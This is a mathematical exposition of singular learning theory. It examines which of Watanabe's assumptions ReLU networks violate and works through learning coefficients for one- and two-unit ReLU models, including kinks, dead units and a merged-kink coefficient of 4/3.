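# Singular learning theory beyond analytic models: ReLU networks, non-analytic losses and models that cannot express the truth

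## What the theory proves and what it assumes

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that studies Bayesian learning in models where many different parameters produce the same distribution. Such models include neural networks, mixture models and hidden Markov models. Sumio Watanabe has developed the theory since the late 1990s using algebraic geometry. Classical theory assumes that every parameter gives a different distribution and that the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum. Watanabe's theorems don't require these assumptions. They relate a learner's performance on large data sets to a single number, the learning coefficient, which measures how much volume the nearly optimal parameters occupy.

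The proofs rely on power series, a bounded set of parameters, and a restriction on how the data may relate to the model. Modern deep learning often violates all three assumptions. The activation function ReLU, max(0, t), has a kink at zero, so it has no power series there. Engineers rarely put a hard bound on the weights, and no network reproduces the distribution of natural text or images exactly. Which predictions still hold depends on which step of the proof each violation affects.

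### Excess loss and volume

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each parameter w in a subset W of d-dimensional space. For a neural network, w lists all the weights. The data X₁, …, X_n come independently from an unknown true distribution q(x). A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(w), which is a probability density over parameters. The learner multiplies the prior by the probability of the data under each parameter, then rescales the product to integrate to one, which gives the posterior. To predict the next data point, the learner averages p(x|w) over the posterior.

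Let L(w) = −E[log p(X|w)] be the expected log loss at w. The excess loss K(w) is L(w) minus the minimum of L over all parameters, and the optimal set W₀ contains the parameters with K(w) = 0. If some parameter reproduces q exactly, q is called realizable, and K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to p(·|w).

A model is regular when W₀ is a single point and the matrix of second derivatives of K is positive definite there, so that K is bowl-shaped near that point, as classical theory assumes. Otherwise the model is singular. For example, take a linear network with one weight b in its first layer and one weight a in its second, whose output is abx plus Gaussian noise. If the true output is pure noise, K is a constant times a²b², and W₀ is a cross containing every point with a = 0 or b = 0. The network is singular because the cross has infinitely many points, and all the second derivatives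 of K are zero at its centre.

The volume function v(ε) is the prior probability of the parameters whose excess loss is at most ε. For analytic K, meaning that K equals a convergent power series near every point, v shrinks in a fixed pattern as ε goes to zero:

v(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold, and the integer m is the multiplicity. A small λ means a large share of the prior mass lies on parameters that are close to optimal.

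Both numbers can be read off by hand in simple cases. Take a uniform prior on [−1, 1] and K = w². The condition w² ≤ ε means |w| ≤ √ε, so v(ε) = √ε, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Now take a uniform prior on the square [−1, 1]² and K = a²b². The product of two independent uniform numbers on [0, 1] is at most t with probability t(1 + log 1/t), and setting t = √ε gives

v(ε) = √ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε)

so λ = 1/2 again but m = 2. The bowl K = a² + b² on the same square has v(ε) = πε/4, hence λ = 1. At ε = 0.000001 the cross holds about 0.8 percent of the prior and the bowl less than a millionth, a ratio of about ten thousand to one between two models with the same number of parameters.

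Measuring volume only in a small neighbourhood of a point in W₀ gives that point's local learning coefficient. The global λ is the smallest of these local coefficients (Pepin Lehalleur, *Singular learning theory*, 2024). On the cross, every point has local coefficient 1/2, but only the centre has multiplicity 2.

### The two theorems

The free energy F_n is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model, averaged over the prior, gives to the data:

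F_n = −log ∫ p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(X_n|w) φ(w) dw

Bayesian statisticians compare models by it, and a lower value is better. For a realizable truth Watanabe proved that

F_n = nS_n + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1)

Here S_n is the average of −log q(X_i) over the data, which does not depend on the model, and O_p(1) is a random term that stays bounded in probability as n grows. In a regular model λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard rule for choosing between models. Singular models have a smaller penalty. For the two-weight network above, it is ½ log n − log log n, compared with log n under the BIC.

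An early version of the result, in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, already contained both logarithmic terms. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) traces the result from the expected value of F_n in the realizable case, to F_n as a random variable, to truths outside the model. The last case replaces nS_n with nL_n(w₀), the loss of an optimal parameter on the data, and needs an extra condition. Free energy is also a code length. Troiani and Murfet (2026) use the formula this way in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, where they prove that, for computable models that meet Watanabe's hypotheses, λ is the coefficient of log n in an upper bound on the length of an idealised shortest description of the data.

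The second theorem concerns prediction. Let G_n be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the learner's averaged prediction. For a realizable truth,

E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n)

where o(1/n) is a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/n. The two theorems are connected, because the expected generalization error equals the expected increase in free energy from one more data point, minus the entropy of the truth. The increase of λ log n from n to n + 1 is about λ/n, while the log log n term contributes only about 1/(n log n). This subtraction explains the formula without proving it: a bounded remainder in F_n could still jump from one n to the next by more than 1/n. Watanabe therefore derives the prediction theorem from a finer analysis of the posterior.

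Both λ and m depend on the truth as well as on the model. If the true slope s in the two-weight example changes from zero to a small nonzero value, the optimal set becomes the smooth hyperbola ab = s, and m drops from 2 to 1. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) makes the general point that neither number varies continuously with the true distribution. A good estimate of q therefore does not automatically yield a good estimate of λ.

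### The geometric half of the proof

Let f(x, w) = log(p₀(x)/p(x|w)) be the log likelihood ratio, where p₀ is the distribution that the optimal parameters share. Its expected value is K(w), and its average over the data is the empirical excess loss K_n(w). Apart from the term nS_n, the free energy is −log ∫ exp(−nK_n(w)) φ(w) dw. If K_n could be replaced by K, the integrand exp(−nK(w)) would be near one where K is well below 1/n and negligible where K is well above it. The integral would then be roughly v(1/n), the prior probability of parameters with excess loss at most 1/n, and −log v(1/n) is λ log n − (m−1) log log n plus a constant. The geometric half of the proof therefore has to show why v follows a power law with a logarithmic factor.

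For a monomial, a product of powers of the coordinates, direct integration answers it, as in the case of a²b². Heisuke Hironaka's theorem of 1964 on the resolution of singularities reduces every other analytic K to that case. It supplies a change of coordinates w = g(u), from a curved space that finitely many coordinate patches cover, such that in each patch

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^h₁ ⋯ u_d^h_d|

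with whole-number exponents and a positive function b. The factor |g′(u)| is the Jacobian, which records how the map stretches volume. The map is one-to-one away from the optimal set, so it loses no information about the integral. The learning coefficient is then the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j) over all coordinates and all patches, and m is the largest number of coordinates that reach this minimum together in one patch.

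Watanabe's 2012 paper works an example through, with K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. Up to constants, this is the excess loss of a three-weight network with output aσ(bx) + cx and the activation σ(t) = t + t², when the true output is zero. In the decisive patch one keeps a and b and replaces c by a new coordinate s through c = ab(bs − 1). Then ab + c = ab²s, and

K = a²b⁴(1 + s²)

The Jacobian is |a|b². The coordinate a gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the coordinate b gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. No other patch gives a smaller value, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. A regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2, twice as large.

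The proof uses another way to find λ and m, through the zeta function ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw, extended to complex z. This function's largest pole is at −λ and has order m. For K = w² on [−1, 1], the integral is 1/(2z + 1), which has a simple pole at −1/2. For a²b², it is 1/(2z + 1)², which has a double pole at −1/2. An inverse transform then gives the asymptotic behaviour of v from the poles. When K is analytic, λ is always rational because the exponents h_j and k_j are whole numbers.

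### The statistical half

K_n is not K. It is a random function, and the posterior gathers exactly where replacing one by the other is most dangerous. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, puts the difficulty in one line:

nK_n(w) = nK(w) − √(nK(w)) A_n(w)

where A_n(w) is the sum of (K(w) − f(X_i, w))/√K(w) over the data, divided by √n. At any fixed w with K(w) > 0 the central limit theorem applies, and A_n(w) becomes Gaussian. On the optimal set, however, numerator and denominator both vanish, and A_n is 0/0.

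Even a regular model has this problem. Let the data be points (x, y) with standard Gaussian noise around an unknown mean (a, b), and let the true mean be the origin. Then K = (a² + b²)/2 and f = −(ax + by) + (a² + b²)/2. As (a, b) approaches the origin along a ray at angle θ, the ratio f/√K tends to −√2 (x cos θ + y sin θ). This limit depends on θ, so no value at the origin makes the ratio continuous. The substitution b = ab′ solves this, because the new coordinate b′ = b/a keeps track of the direction. It also turns a² + b² into a²(1 + b′²), a monomial times a positive function.

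In general the repair takes the shape of Watanabe's standard form:

f(x, g(u)) = u^k a(x, u)

where u^k abbreviates the monomial whose square is K(g(u)), and a(x, u) is analytic in u. Resolution of K alone does not guarantee that f can be divided by u^k. The missing ingredient is relatively finite variance, the condition that the mean square of f is at most a constant times its mean K. Under this bound f must vanish at least as fast as u^k wherever u^k vanishes, and since f is analytic in u, the division goes through. Watanabe (2018), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, remarks that the argument needs both ingredients.

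With the standard form in hand,

nK_n(g(u)) = n u^(2k) − √n u^k ξ_n(u)

where ξ_n(u) is the sum of u^k − a(X_i, u) over the data, divided by √n. This process has a definite value everywhere, including on the optimal set, and as n grows it converges in law to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite collection of points are jointly Gaussian. Put t = n u^(2k), so that √t is the absolute value of √n u^k. The integrand in the free energy becomes exp(−t ± √t ξ_n(u)), with the sign of u^k. The region that matters has t of order one, and there the fluctuation multiplies the integrand by a random factor of order one. It changes the O_p(1) term and leaves λ log n and (m−1) log log n alone.

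Fluctuations do affect generalization error at order 1/n. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, gives formulas with a second constant ν, the singular fluctuation, for learners who raise the likelihood to a power β before applying Bayes' rule. At β = 1, ordinary Bayesian learning, ν cancels from the expected generalization error, leaving λ/n. It remains in the expected training error, which is (λ − 2ν)/n for a realizable truth. The geometry of K is therefore enough to predict test performance, but predicting training performance also requires the fluctuations.

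### The exact assumptions

Watanabe's book of 2009 states the hypotheses as "fundamental conditions" in its Definitions 6.1 and 6.3. His book of 2018 relaxes realizability, according to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which needs both. The 2012 paper sets out the relaxed version compactly:

- **Parameter set.** W is closed and bounded (compact), has interior points, and consists of the points that satisfy finitely many inequalities π_j(w) ≥ 0 with analytic π_j. Some optimal parameter lies in the interior.
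- **Prior.** φ = φ₁φ₂, where φ₁ ≥ 0 is analytic and φ₂ > 0 has derivatives of every order.
- **Log likelihood ratio.** On an open set containing W, the map from w to the function f(·, w) is analytic with values in L^s(q), the space of functions whose s-th power is integrable under q, for some s ≥ 6.
- **One optimal distribution.** All parameters in W₀ give the same distribution p₀.
- **Relatively finite variance.** There are constants ε > 0 and c > 0 such that E[f(X, w)] ≥ c E[f(X, w)²] whenever K(w) ≤ ε.

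The condition on f requires its power series in w to converge for all data points together, in the norm of L^s(q). Having a power series for each fixed x is not enough, because the range of convergence could shrink towards zero as x grows. The required s varies between accounts. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) requires only s = 2, which suffices for the results used there. *From Global to Local* (2025) adds that every p(x|w) must have the same support as q, so that no parameter makes an observable data point impossible. Watanabe's 2024 review also simplifies the prior by assuming it is smooth and vanishes outside a compact set in the interior of W, so the argument does not have to deal with the boundary.

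| Assumption | Where the proof relies on it | Network practice that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Compact parameter set with analytic boundary | Geometric half: finitely many patches cover the optimal set. Statistical half: fluctuations stay bounded over all of W | Weights with no hard limit, including those under a Gaussian prior, the Bayesian counterpart of weight decay |
| Prior of the form φ₁φ₂ | Geometric half: zeros of the prior join the Jacobian in the exponents h_j | L1 penalties, whose prior has a kink at zero; pruning schemes that give exact zeros positive probability |
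| Analytic log likelihood ratio | Geometric half: K is analytic, so resolution applies. Statistical half: f can be divided by u^k | ReLU, leaky ReLU and max pooling |
| One optimal distribution | Statistical half: f vanishes on the whole optimal set | A network too small for its task, when two different functions fit equally well |
| Relatively finite variance | Statistical half: it forces f to vanish as fast as u^k | Training on natural data that no parameter reproduces, where the bound may fail |

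Besides the conditions in the table, the theorems assume that the number of data points grows while the model stays fixed, and that the learner uses the exact posterior. Practitioners instead train very large networks by stochastic gradient descent, which takes noisy downhill steps to a single setting of the parameters. The theorems therefore describe an idealised learner even when the network meets every condition in the table.

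The theory's conclusions can still hold when an assumption fails. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) describes the conditions as sufficient but not necessary, and says that most can be relaxed case by case. Some can be relaxed much further than others.

The assumption about the prior is the easiest to relax. If the prior density lies between two positive constants near the optimal set, it changes v(ε) by at most a constant factor, so the kink in an L1 penalty affects neither λ nor m. This argument does not cover a prior that puts positive probability on exact zeros, because such a prior has no density.

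*A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* observes that the parameter space need not be compact if the optimal set is, because parameters far from the optimal set then contribute an exponentially small amount to the free energy. This argument assumes that K stays above some positive constant far from the optimal set. It does not apply directly to a ReLU network, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the function unchanged, so the optimal set can be unbounded.

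Relatively finite variance holds automatically in the regular case. It also holds for a realizable truth, provided the tails of f are under control, and the usual regression model shows why. Suppose the true output is h₀(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², the network computes h_w(x), and δ is the difference h_w − h₀. Then

K = E[δ²]/(2σ²)

E[f²] = 2K + E[δ⁴]/(4σ⁴)

If |δ| never exceeds D, the second line is at most (2 + D²/(2σ²))K, which is the required bound. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) checks Watanabe's hypotheses one by one for polynomial models with Gaussian noise, where f extends to all complex parameters and every condition holds. The variance bound does not require polynomials or power series, so it also applies to a ReLU network with bounded inputs and weights, as long as the network can express the truth. For real data, the assumption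 has much weaker support, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* calls it unclear how reasonable it is.

The geometric results do not strictly require K to be analytic. Suppose K lies between two positive multiples of an analytic function K₁. Every volume for K then lies between two volumes for K₁ at levels that differ by a constant factor, so K and K₁ have the same λ and m. Watanabe's 2022 review makes the related observation that the theory still works when K is an analytic function times a positive one. The statistical results need more than a comparison of K, because the fluctuations depend on the log likelihood ratio f, and two models with similar K can have quite different f. Section 7.8 of the 2009 book therefore places analytic bounds on f itself, which extends the theory to some non-analytic models, including mixtures of normal distributions with a known common variance.

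Pepin Lehalleur describes K as only piecewise analytic for ReLU networks and sees two ways forward. Mathematicians could rebuild the theory for subanalytic functions, a wider class that allows kinks. This would be technically daunting, though the basic ingredients seem to exist. Alternatively, practitioners can treat the loss as close enough to analytic, which he says works well in experiments.

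## One ReLU unit: where the loss stops being analytic

The smallest ReLU model that breaks the analyticity assumption has one unit and one parameter, b, and its behavior can be worked out with a few short integrals. The input x is uniform on [−1, 1], and the output is relu(x − b) plus Gaussian noise of variance one. The unit outputs zero when x is below b, and its output rises with slope one above b. The true value is b = 0. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) gives this model as a minimal example of a ReLU network whose excess loss is not analytic.

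### A kink at the true parameter

With noise of variance one, the excess loss is half the mean squared difference between the model's output and the true output. Take b > 0 first. Both outputs are zero for negative x. Between 0 and b the true output is x while the model still outputs zero, and above b the two differ by exactly b. The input density is 1/2, so

K(b) = ¼ [∫₀ᵇ x² dx + b²(1 − b)] = b²/4 − b³/6

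For b < 0 the model switches on too early. Its output exceeds the true output by x + |b| between b and 0, and by |b| everywhere above 0, which gives

K(b) = ¼ [|b|³/3 + b²] = b²/4 − b³/12

At b = 0 the two formulas have the same value, slope and second derivative (1/2), but the third derivative is −1 on the right and −1/2 on the left. K therefore has no third derivative at b = 0, so it cannot have a power series there. The posterior concentrates at this point as data accumulate.

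The kink lands on the true parameter for a reason. Write q for the input density and h for the true output, whatever function that may be. Differentiating the excess loss twice gives

K″(b) = P(X > b) − q(b)h(b)

The first term is the probability that the unit is active. The other comes from the inputs that cross the kink as b moves. If q and h both have power series at b, so does K. Only a kink or jump in the truth or in the input density can stop K from being analytic. Here h is a ReLU with its kink at 0, so K″ has a kink at 0 too. Whenever one ReLU network learns a function that another produced, the learner's kinks have to end up on the truth's kinks, which is where the loss stops being analytic.

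None of this changes the learning coefficient. For |b| ≤ 1 the excess loss lies between b²/12 and b²/3, so it has the same λ and m as b², namely λ = 1/2 and m = 1, the values for a regular model with one parameter. With a uniform prior on [−1, 1] the volume function is

v(ε) = 2√ε + ε/3 + ⋯

An analytic loss with a quadratic minimum in one variable would produce only odd powers of √ε under this prior, so the term ε/3 comes from the kink. This term shifts the deterministic part of the free energy by an amount of order 1/√n, which is negligible compared with the bounded random term.

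### Dead units

A small change to the inputs has a much larger effect. Let x be uniform on [−1, 0] and let the true output be zero. For every b ≥ 0 the unit is dead, meaning that it outputs zero on every input the data distribution can produce, and K(b) = 0. For b between −1 and 0 the unit is active on the inputs between b and 0, and

K(b) = ½ ∫ (x + |b|)² dx = |b|³/6

where the integral runs from b to 0. The cube has a simple source. A fraction |b| of the inputs activates the unit, and on those inputs the squared error is of order b².

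An analytic function on an interval that vanishes on some smaller interval vanishes everywhere. K is zero on a whole interval and positive elsewhere, so it cannot be analytic, and this time the volume function changes its character. Under a uniform prior on [−1, 1],

v(ε) = ½ + ½(6ε)^(1/3)

As ε goes to zero, v tends to 1/2 instead of zero, so λ = 0. In *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* (2009), Watanabe proves that λ is positive under his assumptions. A nonzero analytic K vanishes only on a set of volume zero, so its optimal set cannot contain half the prior mass.

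Every parameter with b ≥ 0 assigns the data the same probability as the true distribution, so the free energy is at most nS_n + log 2 for every n. The expected generalization error at sample size n is the amount by which the expected free energy minus the entropy term increases when one more observation is added. Summed over all sample sizes from n = 0, these errors therefore total at most log 2, about 0.69. If they followed the usual law λ/n with positive λ, the sum would diverge.

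If b is restricted to b ≤ 0, the volume function is (6ε)^(1/3), so λ = 1/3. This value also lies outside the analytic theory. In one variable, a non-negative analytic K has an even leading power b^(2k) at an interior minimum, so with a positive prior density its learning coefficient is 1/(2k) (1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on). The value 1/3 depends on the input density near the edge of its range. If that density is proportional to |x|^α near 0, for some α > −1, the same integral gives K a power 3 + α, and λ becomes 1/(3 + α), which is irrational when α is.

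In larger networks, whether a unit can die depends on its layer and on the inputs. A first-layer unit with nonzero incoming weights always becomes active somewhere on an unbounded input space, so it can die only if the inputs stay inside a limited region. A unit in a later layer receives the non-negative outputs of other ReLU units, so negative incoming weights and a negative bias make it inactive on every input. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) counts the independent ways in which small parameter changes alter the network's function. The rescaling symmetry lowers this count by one for each hidden unit, and a unit that stays inactive under small parameter changes lowers it further.

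Dead units also affect Bayesian learning and gradient descent differently. In the first example, with inputs on [−1, 1], the unit is dead for every b ≥ 1, and K is constant at 1/12 there. The slope is zero, so gradient descent that starts on this plateau stays on it. The posterior's weight on the plateau, by contrast, falls exponentially with n. When the network has more units than the truth needs, leaving the extra units dead is optimal. Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, obtain a smaller bound on the free energy when the inputs are bounded or non-negative.

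### Gaussian inputs without a bias

Gaussian inputs have no edge, and their density is analytic. With a bias they bring their own trouble, in the form of losses that can be extremely flat, but without one the excess loss has a closed form. Let x be a standard Gaussian vector, and compare a student unit relu(w·x) with a teacher relu(v·x) at an angle θ between 0 and π. Then

E[relu(w·x) relu(v·x)] = (1/2π) ‖w‖ ‖v‖ [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

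The derivation needs only the plane containing w and v. Both units are active on a wedge of that plane with opening angle π − θ, and integrating the product of two cosines over the wedge gives the expression in brackets. *Analysis and Extension of Arc-Cosine Kernels for Large Margin Classification* (Cho and Saul, 2011) studies a family of such formulas, and this one is the case n = 1, up to a factor of 2.

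If w and v both have length one, each unit has mean square 1/2, and the excess loss is

K = 1/2 − (1/2π) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] = θ²/4 − |θ|³/(6π) + ⋯

The absolute value appears because θ is now a signed angle, positive on one side of the teacher and negative on the other. The result has the same form as in the uniform case, a quadratic term plus a cubic term that is not analytic at the truth. At 0.1 radians the cubic term is about 2 percent of the quadratic one.

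The same holds when the student's length also varies. *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk* (2018) derives the matrix of second derivatives for a single unit with a teacher of length one. At the teacher the matrix is half the identity, and elsewhere it has an extra term proportional to sin θ. Because the angle is unsigned, sin θ behaves like |θ| near zero, so the second derivatives are continuous at the teacher but have a kink. The minimum is non-degenerate in all d directions, so λ = d/2, as in a regular model.

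*An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network* (2017) observes that averaging over inputs smooths out the ReLU and leaves a single singularity, at w = 0, where the gradient of the expected loss jumps. This is the only point where the gradient is discontinuous, but the loss fails to be analytic on the whole line through the origin and the teacher, because the formula has an |θ|³ term at θ = 0 and a similar one at θ = π.

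### Three levels of non-analyticity

"The loss of a ReLU network is not analytic" can refer to three different objects, and they are rough to different degrees.

For the unit with inputs uniform on [−1, 1], the loss on one data point (x, y) is ½(y − relu(x − b))², up to a constant. As b increases through x, the slope of this loss jumps from y to 0. A data set of n points therefore produces n kinks, many of them near the true parameter, b = 0. With n = 10,000, the posterior for b has a standard deviation of about 0.014, and roughly 140 kinks lie within one standard deviation of the truth. Every neighbourhood of b = 0, however small, contains a kink for some possible data point.

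**The population loss.** Averaging over x smooths the kinks enough that the excess loss K has two continuous derivatives. However, K″ is not the average of the second derivatives of the loss on each data point. Away from its kink, the loss on one data point has second derivative 1 if x > b and 0 otherwise, which averages to P(X > b). The true curvature is K″(b) = P(X > b) − q(b)h(b). At b = 0.75 the average is 0.125, while K″ is −0.25, so software that differentiates the loss point by point would compute positive curvature where the population loss curves downwards. The average and K″ agree at the true parameter, b = 0, because h(0) = 0.

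**The function-valued map.** The map from b to the whole function relu(x − b) is the roughest of the objects that involve an average. We measure the distance between two functions by their root mean square difference over inputs, which is the norm of the space L²(q). In this norm, the map has a first derivative, the step function equal to −1 for x > b and 0 for x < b, but no second derivative. Moving b by a small amount t changes the step function by 1 on a strip of inputs with probability t/2, so the distance between the old and new step functions is √(t/2). Dividing by t gives 1/√(2t), which grows without limit as t shrinks. The second derivative would have to be a delta function, an infinitely narrow spike at x = b with total weight one, which is not in L²(q). Cho and Saul met the same obstacle with features built from step functions. The squared distance between nearby feature vectors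 grows linearly with the displacement instead of quadratically, so these features have no ordinary Riemannian geometry.

The delta function affects the excess loss K less severely because it enters K's second derivatives only when multiplied by the residual, the difference between model and truth. Murfet and colleagues write these second derivatives as a sum of two averages. One contains products of first derivatives of the network's output, and the other contains the output's second derivative times the residual. For the ReLU unit, the second average picks out the residual at x = b, which gives the term −q(b)h(b). The residual is zero at the truth, so the delta function produces only a kink in K″ there.

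Watanabe assumes that the function-valued map is analytic. This implies that K is analytic, but analyticity of K cannot replace the assumption, because the proof in *A Limit Theorem in Singular Regression Problem* also uses the map's power series to bound the random fluctuations ξ_n(u) and their slopes. Those bounds control how much posterior mass lies away from the optimal set.

The bound on the slopes fails for the ReLU unit, but the conclusion it supports still holds. Here the log likelihood ratio divided by b serves as the standard form, and this quotient has a limit in L² at b = 0. Its root mean square slope near the truth is of order 1/√|b|. The posterior has width of order 1/√n, so the relevant slope is of order n^(1/4), and the quotient changes across that width by order n^(−1/4), which tends to zero. Statisticians call a model with this kind of first derivative differentiable in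 quadratic mean. Classical theory for regular models can use this property without a second derivative for each data point, and it gives F_n = nS_n + ½ log n + O_p(1), the same formula that Watanabe's theorem would give with λ = 1/2.

### Inputs with finitely many values

The smoothing requires inputs that vary continuously. Wang (2026) uses the Gaussian formula to study training in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, and states explicitly that the hyperplanes where units switch on or off must have probability zero under the input distribution. If x takes only finitely many values, some parameters violate this condition, and the population loss keeps the kinks of the individual data points. For the unit with true bias 0, the slope of K drops by px whenever b increases through a positive input value x of probability p.

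In exchange, the loss is simpler between the kinks. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape* (Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues, 2023) divides the parameter space of a two-layer network according to which units are active on which inputs. For ten inputs in general position in the plane, a single unit without a bias has 20 regions, and three units have 20³ = 8,000. Inside a region, the output is linear in each layer's weights separately, so the squared loss is a polynomial. The paper's result concerns a training set, but the same division works for a population with finitely many inputs. Linear inequalities bound each region, so resolution of singularities applies within each one. The learning coefficient of the whole model is the smallest of the resulting coefficients, and it is rational.

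The one-unit examples change accordingly. If no input value equals 0, K is exactly ½P(X > 0)b² near the truth and the log likelihood ratio is a polynomial in b there, so both are analytic and need no repair. If x = 0 has positive probability, the second derivative of K jumps at the truth, but λ is still 1/2 as long as some inputs are positive. Dead units can still occur. With a true output of zero and inputs −1 and −1/2, the unit is dead for every b ≥ −1/2, and λ is again 0. But K now rises quadratically as b falls below −1/2, so restricting b to b ≤ −1/2 gives λ = 1/2 instead of 1/3.

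A finite data set can make the loss harder to minimize by gradient descent. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2017) notes that, for some finite data sets, the loss of even a single neuron has many local minima that are not global.

### Which failures matter

The kink at the true parameter is harmless for two reasons. K lies between two positive multiples of an analytic function, which fixes λ and m, and the model has a first derivative in L², which controls the fluctuations. Both reasons require the quadratic term. When a two-unit model is fitted to a one-unit truth, that term vanishes in some direction, and the cubic term, negligible here, helps determine λ.

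If the unit has a dead region, K cannot lie between two positive multiples of an analytic function K₁. Such a K₁ would vanish throughout the dead region and therefore everywhere, which would force K to vanish everywhere too. On one side of the boundary, K may look like an ordinary power, but the exponent depends on the inputs near the edge of their range.

Experiments have so far done little to distinguish the two kinds of failure. Murfet and colleagues estimated λ for small two-layer networks with five hidden units and 21 parameters, once with ReLU and once with SiLU, a smooth analytic activation. For three truths of increasing complexity, the ReLU estimates were 0.526, 0.540 and 0.555, and the SiLU estimates were 0.522, 0.539 and 0.556. The estimates are close, but the SiLU was so sharp that it differs visibly from a ReLU only in a narrow band around zero, and with 1,000 data points the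 experiment could hardly have detected a difference. The estimates are also far below 8, the value they calculate for the most complex truth if K rises quadratically away from the optimal set. They conclude that K is not quadratic there. The sampler may instead have failed, at this sample size, to resolve the immediate neighbourhood of the optimal set.

*Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) compares estimated local learning coefficients with the curvature of the loss at five parameters of a ReLU network, for three architectures, and finds no clear support for a theorem that assumes an analytic loss. The paper attributes this to the ReLU's lack of smoothness at zero. The choice of parameters suggests dead units as a more specific cause. All five parameters make the network's output zero, and dead units are an easy way to do that in a ReLU network.

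## Two ReLU units fitting one: a learning coefficient of 4/3

A second unit gives the smallest ReLU network in which the cubic term changes the learning coefficient. The output is

h(x) = a₁ relu(x − b₁) + a₂ relu(x − b₂)

plus Gaussian noise of variance one. The true output is still relu(x), and x is again uniform on [−1, 1]. The network can reproduce the truth by placing both kinks at zero and splitting the slope between the units, so that b₁ = b₂ = 0 and a₁ + a₂ = 1. Call these parameters merged points. With a₁ and a₂ positive, they form a line segment in the four-dimensional parameter space.

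Fixing the incoming weights at one loses no generality, because the rescaling symmetry means that free positive weights would only add directions along which the loss is constant.

### The loss near a merged point

Three combinations of the parameters control the loss:

u = a₁ + a₂ − 1

s = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

t = (b₂ − b₁)/2

The network's error equals ux − s to the right of zero and both kinks, so u is an error in slope and s is an error in offset. The number t is half the signed distance between the kinks.

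Suppose first that u = s = 0 and t > 0. The kinks then sit at −2a₂t and 2a₁t, on opposite sides of zero, and the error vanishes outside the interval between them. Inside, it rises in a straight line from zero at the left kink to 2a₁a₂t at x = 0, then falls back to zero at the right kink. Squaring this triangle and integrating gives

K = (2/3) a₁²a₂² |t|³

The triangle's height and width are both proportional to t, and the loss is of the order of the squared height times the width, so it scales as |t|³. For a₁ = a₂ = 1/2, the kinks sit at ±t and K = |t|³/24. Moving them apart from 0 to ±0.1 raises K by about 0.00004. Moving a single unit's kink from 0 to 0.1 raises K by 56 times as much.

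For general u and s, K lies between two positive multiples of

u² + s² + |t|³

To prove this, we keep a₁ and t fixed and adjust the other parameters until u = s = 0. Because relu never changes faster than its argument, this moves the output by at most a constant times |u| + |s| at every input. The error is therefore the triangle plus a remainder of that size, which gives the upper bound on K. For the lower bound, the inputs between 1/2 and 1 lie to the right of both kinks, where the error is ux − s. Its mean square over these inputs is at least a constant times u² + s², so u² + s² is at most a constant times K. Subtracting the remainder from the error leaves the triangle, so the triangle's mean square is also at most a constant times K.

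The volume is now easy to compute. The change of coordinates from (a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂) to (a₁, u, s, t) stretches volume by a nearly constant factor, and a₁ does not affect the comparison function. At fixed t, the condition u² + s² + |t|³ ≤ ε describes a disc of area π(ε − |t|³). Integrating over t gives

(3π/2) ε^(4/3)

The local learning coefficient is therefore λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3, with multiplicity m = 1. A regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2. A smooth activation replaces |t|³ with t⁴, which lowers λ from 4/3 to 5/4.

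Unlike in the single-unit case, K cannot lie between two positive multiples of an analytic function. Along the line a₁ = a₂ = 1/2, b = ±t, any non-negative analytic function that vanishes only at t = 0 starts with an even power of t, but K starts with |t|³. However, K is comparable to the polynomial u² + s² + t³ where t ≥ 0 and to u² + s² − t³ where t ≤ 0, so the volume still follows a power law.

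### The rest of the optimal set

The network can also reproduce the truth with one unit alone, when a₁ = 1, b₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0. If the second unit's kink b₂ lies strictly between −1 and 1 and away from zero, K is comparable to (a₁ − 1)² + b₁² + a₂² near such a point. The local coefficient is 3/2, because b₂ is free and K grows quadratically in the other three parameters.

If b₂ is also zero, the parameter is an endpoint of the segment of merged points. Near this endpoint, K is comparable to u² + s² + a₂²|t|³. The last term has coefficient 1/3, the smaller of 1/2 from a₂ and 1/3 from t, so the total is again 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 4/3.

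The remaining possibility is that the second unit is dead, with b₂ ≥ 1. Where b₂ > 1, K depends only on a₁ and b₁, and the local coefficient is 1. If the prior allows such values, the global λ is therefore 1. The posterior odds of a dead second unit against a merged pair then grow like n^(1/3), which is 100 at a million data points, multiplied by a constant that depends on the prior.

A prior that stops exactly at b₂ = 1 changes the global coefficient to 4/3. Near that edge, the second unit adds a loss of a₂²(1 − b₂)³/12, and the cubed factor also contributes 1/3.

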